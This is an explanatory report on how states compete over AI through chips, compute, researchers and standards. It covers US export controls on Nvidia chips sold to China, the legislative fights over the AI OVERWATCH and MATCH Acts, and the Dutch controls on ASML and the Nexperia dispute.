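# How states compete over AI through chips, computing power, researchers and standards

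## How chips, computing power and researchers become leverage

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a few scarce inputs: specialised chips, data centres to house them, electricity to run the data centres, and people who can build and use AI models. States that want influence over AI try to control these inputs, and some also try to shape the technical standards that AI products follow. Competition intensified in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. China has since imposed its own controls on rare earth metals. Dozens of other governments have published plans for "sovereign AI", which the London think tank Chatham House defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests.

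Every state depends on others for some of what it needs for AI. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls full self-sufficiency "structurally infeasible for almost any country", and Chatham House says this is also true of the United States and China. A state gains leverage when it can withhold something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

### From chip design to data centre

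Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that went on sale in 2024, is designed in California, but Nvidia owns no factory that could make it. Its engineers lay out the chip's 80 billion transistors with electronic design automation, software that places the circuits and checks them before manufacturing. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for this software, and the third large supplier, Siemens EDA, has a German owner and an American head office. Google, Amazon and AMD design competing AI chips, as does Huawei in China, but Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

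The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips. It is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can produce features smaller than a virus. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes these machines. It relies on German mirrors and on a light source that its subsidiary develops in San Diego.

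AI chips carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, because a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. HBM is the most expensive component of the chip. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of it. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package, using a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

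The foundry is the best-known bottleneck in this chain, but it has not always been the tightest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Packaging held back output in late 2024 and early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* shows, and by the end of 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest constraint. A memory shortage gives South Korea more bargaining power even if no country changes its laws.

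Manufacturers fit the packaged chips into servers for data centres, where a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### What compute does, and how US law measures it

AI developers need computing power, or compute, both to train models and to run them. Training a model takes thousands of chips running for weeks to adjust the model's internal values as it processes huge quantities of text and other data. More compute allows a larger model, more data and more experiments. Running the finished model, called inference, takes compute for every answer, and a software agent that works on a task for hours uses far more than a chatbot that replies once. A country short of chips therefore has trouble building strong models and serving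 them to many users. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that disclose a breakdown.

Training methods matter as well as compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of training data. Better methods let a country do more with the chips it has, but the same methods also help countries with more chips.

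To restrict chips by their power, a government has to measure that power. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Commerce Department wrote into its chip controls in October 2023 with the rule that the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and the factor of 2 is there because these count as two operations. Chipmakers usually include both in their datasheet figures, so in practice the calculation is the datasheet figure times the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

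Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The datasheet shows a figure twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the US definition uses the lower, "dense" rate. With 16-bit numbers, the H200 performs half as many operations per second, so its TPP is the same. The definition includes bit length because halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a limit on operations alone would depend on the number format. The main threshold in the 2023 rule is 4,800, less than a third of the H200's score.

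TPP leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as its older H100, but it has about three-quarters more memory and moves data to and from it about 40% faster, which helps greatly when running large models. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute, a measure of arithmetic alone, grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A limit on TPP alone therefore restricts training more effectively than inference.

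### Where the world's compute is

The best current figures come from customs records. Almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, so trade data show roughly where the chips go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is about 18% when counted by number of chips, because its chips are weaker on average.

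Other measures give the same ranking but differ on the size of the gap. An Epoch AI dataset of large computing clusters gave the United States about three-quarters of world performance in May 2025 and China 15%, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by then, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Staff of the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the cluster data for China as a lower bound, because the dataset covers only verified systems. These omissions are too small to reverse the American lead, but China's share could plausibly be several percentage points higher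 than any one series suggests.

### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out to explain when trade gives one country power over another. They drew on research into large networks, which tend to grow unevenly, so that a few nodes, or hubs, end up with far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. They were arguing against a liberal tradition, represented by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, which held that global networks have several competing centres, that dependence runs both ways, and that imbalances shrink over time as newcomers fill the gaps.

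To use a hub for coercion, a state needs legal authority over it, as well as domestic institutions and norms that allow the state to use that authority coercively. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative through which banks send one another payment instructions. The United States and its European allies together had the means to obtain SWIFT's data and, in 2012, to have Iranian banks disconnected. On the internet, U.S. companies dominated both the market and the infrastructure, and the United States could oblige them to hand over information. But it could not shut other countries out, because no domestic institution had the power to demand this.

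Farrell and Newman counted supply chains among the networks that states can exploit, but they tested their argument only on financial messaging and the internet, and had only anecdotal evidence for supply chains. Chips fit their pattern of hubs well, but the condition of legal authority over those hubs is only partly met, because the United States directly governs Nvidia and the design software companies but not ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix. A country's companies and its territory can also hold different positions in the supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies with head offices in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. In Vietnam, local firms hold one position and the territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of connection establishes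 government control.

The main objection to using a chokepoint is that it encourages others to find alternatives. Customers who have been cut off, or expect to be, have a reason to buy a worse substitute, which gives its suppliers sales and experience they would otherwise lack. Farrell and Newman saw this danger. In *Introducing a New Paper on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell warned of American overreach and observed that China and Russia were already working out how to stop others from coercing them.

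The objection that export controls push a country to make its own chips is weaker if replacement takes a long time or if the country would have tried anyway. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so the controls cannot have created that ambition, though they may well have added money and urgency to it. Replacement is also slow where the missing part is an EUV machine or advanced memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But even a chokepoint that lasts ten years loses value over time, and a government that uses one is betting that delaying the target is worth more than keeping it dependent.

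### The legal tools of export control

The basic tool is the licence, a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods and decides on applications. Its review policy matters as much as the list, because BIS can open or close a market by changing the policy alone. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the item, the buyer and the likely use with no default answer, and often attach conditions. Licensing also gives the government information about the trade, a modest form of the panopticon effect. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile as of August 2026, require applicants who want to export AI chips to report the combined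 TPP of each item.

Two further rules extend American controls to goods made abroad. One, the de minimis rule, covers products in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value, usually 25%. Suppose a European company sells a machine for €10 million. If €2 million of that is controlled American content, the share is 20%, which is below the threshold. If it is €3 million, the machine needs a US licence wherever an American-made equivalent would. The threshold drops to 10% for a few embargoed states and to zero for some items.

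The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control some products made abroad with American technology. A chip from a Taiwanese foundry may contain no American parts and still come under US control if American software or equipment helped produce it and the buyer or use falls within the rule. Hardly any advanced chip factory runs without American tools, so the rule can apply to almost all advanced chips. Washington used it in 2020 to restrict Huawei's access to TSMC. The rule gives the United States some authority over foreign hubs, but using it means telling companies in allied countries whom they may sell to.

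### How each instrument can be withheld

These laws suit chips best because chips are physical objects, which customs officers can stop at a border if they know what they are and where they are going. After delivery, the seller's government has little control over a chip, but the chip becomes outdated. Epoch AI found that for leading designs since 2017, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, so a buyer who wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying newer chips.

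A customer in one country can rent a data centre in another and work on it remotely, which weakens controls on chip shipments because the chips never enter the restricted country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use. Unlike a seller of hardware, a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access on any day, and the governments with authority over the provider may be able to order it to. Microsoft, Google and Amazon account for close to two-thirds of revenue in the American cloud market, on which most other countries rely, according to Chatham House.

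Researchers decide where to live. A government can refuse a visa, forbid its own citizens to work on certain projects or, more drastically, stop them from leaving, but it cannot make them productive where they do not want to be. Pay and access to compute often influence their choice more than policy does. Britain's universities helped produce the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. According to Chatham House, that sale began a steady movement of British AI specialists to the United States and out of academia.

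A technical standard gives a state almost nothing to withhold, because its specifications are usually open to anyone who obtains the document. They carry influence only when companies and regulators in other countries build on them. The state that shaped a standard benefits because its own companies already comply while foreign rivals have to adapt. If other countries choose a different specification, that advantage disappears, and export controls cannot restore it.

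## US limits on AI chip sales to China

In October 2022 the United States tried for the first time to keep a whole class of AI chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the Federal Register that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. BIS would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial. The US government has changed the export rules repeatedly since then, and Nvidia has twice designed chips that fell just within the limits.

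### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score, an early form of total processing performance (TPP), was the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. BIS included link speed because developers train a large model by splitting it across thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another. A fast chip with slow links, such as a gaming card, is much less useful for that work.

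Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives a performance score of 4,992. The chip's link runs at 600 GB/s. BIS set both limits at or just below these figures, so it evidently designed them around the A100. The newer H100, at 15,832 and 900 GB/s, easily exceeded both limits.

Nvidia responded by selling versions of its restricted chips with the same processing power but slower links to other chips. The A800, announced in November 2022, matched the A100's processing score of 4,992, and the H800 matched the H100's, which was more than three times the limit. Both had links of 400 GB/s. They could be sold without a licence because a chip needed one only if it crossed the limits for both processing score and link speed. Slower links lengthen training, but engineers can recover much of the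 lost time by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so that arithmetic power alone could bring a chip under control. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. BIS also added a second measure:

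performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the performance density formula counts only silicon made with advanced processes. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density reached 5.92. Without this rule, a company could have sold several small, efficient chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the customer to join into one powerful system.

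Below these limits BIS created a band in which exporters had to notify it before shipping, so that it could object. A chip fell into the band if it had either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's H20, in effect a large, advanced chip with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, fell below all of these thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, which gives a performance density of 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

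The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of each chip.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Restricted from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
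| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Launch in 2024 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, so its advantage depends on the task. To write each word fragment of an answer for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters has to read all of them from memory. The H20 can do that about 57 times a second (4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB) and the H200 about 69 times (4,800 GB/s ÷ 70 GB), a gain of only 20%. When a chip serves many users at once, arithmetic speed becomes the limit and the H200's advantage grows. In training, it can approach 6.7 times. The 2023 rule thus left China a chip that was poor for training and good for inference, just before software agents and models that reason at length made inference far more important.

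### The H20 reversal and the 15% share

The Trump administration closed this gap in April 2025, when it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could not use elsewhere.

Three months later, in July, the administration changed its mind, and Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS its authority, forbids fees for licence applications.

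The US government's 15% share of Nvidia's H20 sales to China raised almost no money, because Beijing did not want the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the aim of selling them was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security holes in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials later discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, 15% of which is $7.5 million.

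### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved qualifying chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so officials may still refuse any application.

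A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, is only slightly below them. It performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,920, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. The bandwidth limit partly fixes the weakness that the H20 exposed. BIS also accepts only products that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, which prevents Nvidia from designing another chip for China alone.

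The concession applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' facilities abroad. So ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could get a licence for a data centre in China more easily than for one in Malaysia.

Applicants must meet several conditions, the most elaborate of which protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. A company may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this cap in terms of total TPP. If Americans had received 600,000 H200s, China and Macau together could receive up to 300,000. The government can check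 shipments against sales records. Diversion of foundry capacity is much harder to verify, because nobody can observe what the foundry would have made without Chinese orders.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test, in the United States, a sample from each batch to confirm the total processing performance (TPP), memory and link speed that the exporter declared. This should stop a company from shipping a stronger chip under a weaker chip's name, but it does not show what happens to the chips after delivery.

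BIS relies on the buyer to keep the chips from restricted users. The buyer must describe the physical security of its site, screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and keep out military users and companies on US blacklists. The exporter must list remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and four other countries. If the buyer rents out its chips as a cloud service, models trained on them may go only to recipients named in the licence, unless BIS agrees otherwise. Read literally, this would stop a cloud customer from publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. There are reasons to doubt such screening. BIS itself wrote in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes restricted uses harder to identify. A Chinese buyer would also be checking on its own government's behaviour for the benefit of a foreign government.

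The 25% charge is an import duty. On the day BIS announced the policy's terms would take effect, Trump's administration had a tariff ready for chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the tariff's performance thresholds as the same as the policy's. An H200 made in Taiwan goes first to the United States, where the importer pays the duty and the laboratory tests its sample, and then to China. Chips that stay in the country for American customers are exempt. Taxing the import avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form, and explains why direct shipments from Taiwan do not qualify.

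### What Nvidia delivered in 2026

The licences produced few sales at first. On 24 February 2026 a US enforcement official said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. By July the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

Beijing was a large part of the reason. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, as Roy recalls in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, explains in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

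China relaxed its position in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which US export law has treated as part of China since 2020. A hundred thousand H200s draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) pointed out that Hong Kong could not supply the power.

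Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave analysts the figure on 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, roughly an eighth of the 660,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The 25% duty on such sales would come to around $600 million if customs valued the chips at their selling price.

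In November Kress also said that Nvidia would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, as Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported. Her statement is stronger evidence that the shipments have ended than a revenue forecast of zero. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported such a forecast in August, even as the first H200s arrived, and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth. The licensing policy has not changed, so the trade could resume if Nvidia, Washington and Beijing all wanted it.

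### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Many members of Congress objected to the H200 decision. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42-2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, licences for advanced AI chips bound for China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. Republicans on the committee were willing to constrain a president of their own party, but the committee's approval does not guarantee the bill a vote in the full House.

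Supporters found another route in July, when Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it is much more likely to become law than a stand-alone bill. A related proposal, the Gain AI Act, failed at this stage in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

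In 2026 the politics favoured the bill's supporters. On 3 December senators from both parties asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hostile questions about chips smuggled to China. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the measure to the defence bill that day, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that by 9 December the measure was in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The same package included two companion bills, on chip security and chipmaking equipment.

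The measure would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already reviews licence applications for those chips under a presumption of denial, so the immediate effect on trade would be small. The measure matters because the president could no longer reverse the policy alone, as Trump did with the H20 in 2025. BIS would still review H200 sales case by case.

### The argument over selling

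Supporters of denying chips to China argue that compute is its main constraint in AI. China has plenty of engineers and electricity, and its companies can raise money, but they cannot buy enough good chips at home. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the chip embargo was. If compute is the main constraint, each H200 sold to China adds to what its developers can do. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. One company's full allowance of 100,000 H200s, which match the H100 in total processing performance, would raise that total by about 5%. If the H200 follows the typical pattern for leading designs, developers will train frontier models on it until about 2028.

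Banks and leading Senate Democrats hold this view. Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim pressed Trump on China policy when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). At the December hearing, Warren accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has compared the sales to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, so Amodei has a commercial interest in blocking the sales, just as Huang has one in making them.

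In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony for the Senate hearing, Huang argued that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, much of which they would have to rewrite and retest to use another company's chips. Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia improve tools that Americans also use. If Washington cuts them off, they have to make Huawei's software work, and Huawei can then offer a better product to the rest of the world. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, made the same argument in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), predicting that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump emphasised jobs, manufacturing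 and the benefit to taxpayers.

The two camps disagree less than their language suggests, and mainly about how far the chips sold to China should lag behind the newest ones. Huang accepted in his testimony that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, and few people in Washington now argue openly for selling China the newest generation.

Supporters' weakest argument for sales at present is that foreign revenue pays for research. In the quarter when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China, those sales made up about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% in a year to $9.2 billion, and its operating income was $77.5 billion. Nvidia could therefore lose its sales to China without having to cut research. The argument would be stronger if demand elsewhere collapsed, or for a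 smaller chipmaker such as AMD.

The argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips is more serious, but it holds only if China is willing to buy them. China turned away most H200s when it could have had them, which suggests that its leaders agree with Huang that buying Nvidia chips would slow Huawei down, and see that as a reason to refuse them. Washington has also made American chips less attractive by repeatedly changing its rules. A Chinese company that planned around the H20 lost its supply in April 2025, regained it that summer and faced new terms the following January. Any prudent buyer would then look for a second supplier, even if Washington now allowed sales for years.

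Better evidence could do much to settle the remaining claim, that sales weaken the incentive to develop substitutes. The answer depends partly on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or of production capacity. If they can already sell everything they make, an imported H200 takes no sale from Huawei and simply gives China more compute, as the supporters of denial expect. If Huawei has chips it cannot sell or idle factory capacity, imports take revenue and experience from it, as Huang expects. The deliveries between August and October 2026 offer a small test. A fall in Huawei's orders or prices among the companies that received H200s would favour selling, while full order books throughout would favour denial. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests a production shortage, though total output alone cannot show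 whether there were buyers for more.

The claim that compute is the main constraint could be tested in a similar way. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August, and other Chinese developers did not. If those two companies train larger models and progress faster than the others, that would support the claim. The comparison would have to account for the American chips that Chinese companies already use in data centres abroad, which may matter more than the H200s that reached China under licence.

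## The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as suppliers

Most of the foreign companies that Nvidia's chips depend on are based in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and each of these countries has authority over something that neither the United States nor China can quickly replace. The US government has still obtained most of what it has asked of them since 2018, though on terms that differ by country.

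### The Netherlands and ASML

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, priced at about $150 million, to a Chinese customer, reportedly the foundry SMIC. US officials looked for a legal way to block the sale, but a Commerce Department audit found too little American content in the machine for the de minimis rule to apply, so they tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop it. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, describes at least four rounds of talks, lobbying by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, and a White House visit in July 2019 at which Prime Minister Mark Rutte received an intelligence report on the risks. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

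ASML went on selling China deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses longer-wavelength light. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can use them to make chips fine enough for AI by exposing the same layer several times. After talks with Washington, the Dutch government began requiring a licence for the more advanced immersion machines on 1 September 2023.

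In October 2023 the United States went further on its own and restricted two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained some American parts (The Star, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, 2024). BIS had removed the 2019 obstacle by cutting the permitted American content from 25% to zero for these machines when they were bound for an advanced Chinese factory. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML had to work with two licensing systems at once.

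The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country controls the machine itself. On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to the two models, and ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) confirmed that the company would apply for licenses to the Dutch government instead of the US government. The Dutch therefore regained the licensing decision by adopting the control that the Americans wanted. They did gain some discretion, as the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) promises case-by-case assessment and stresses that the measure is not an export ban. But if a Dutch minister used that discretion to approve sales that the US government strongly opposed, BIS could rewrite its rule again.

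The two governments also disagreed about maintenance, without which the machines gradually stop working properly. In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines already in China, according to Fortune (2024). By July, US officials were reportedly threatening to use the foreign direct product rule against allies that refused to tighten their controls (van Gerven, 2024). When BIS expanded that rule in December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. In April 2025 the Dutch extended their own licensing to more measuring and inspection equipment, but ASML was still servicing machines in China in late 2026.

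The restrictions have cost ASML little money so far. Chinese factories stocked up before they took effect, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024. China provided nearly a third of total revenue in 2025 and should provide about 20% in 2026, but demand for AI chips elsewhere has more than made up for the decline. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

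The Dutch reached their arrangement with the US executive branch, and Congress could undo it. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 and later moved to pass it as part of the same annual defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act. The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give allied countries that make chip equipment 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones, with one possible extension of 90 days. If a country did not, US officials would have to control its exports themselves, either by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting essential American components. The light source that ASML gets from San Diego is an obvious candidate for such a restriction. The bill covers every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and defines servicing to include remote software updates and maintenance advice.

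Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that when European officials complained to the White House, it replied that the initiative came from Congress alone. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

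ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The bill partly addresses his argument by targeting equipment that China does not yet make in volume at comparable quality, but that criterion does not account for how soon China could do so.

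### The Nexperia dispute

In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government acted against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and found that much of the company was beyond its reach. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, mainly for cars. These are very different from AI processors, but the dispute is the clearest example so far of how China responds when one of these four states moves against a Chinese owner. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech took control of Nexperia in 2019. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe, but about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

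The United States blacklisted Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, but not Nexperia itself. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. In early October other Nexperia executives asked a chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to intervene, and it suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

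Karremans denied acting on American orders. But the court's ruling quoted minutes of a June meeting at which US officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to be exempted from the coming rule. The Dutch may have had good reasons of their own, but the minutes make it hard to treat the decision as purely Dutch.

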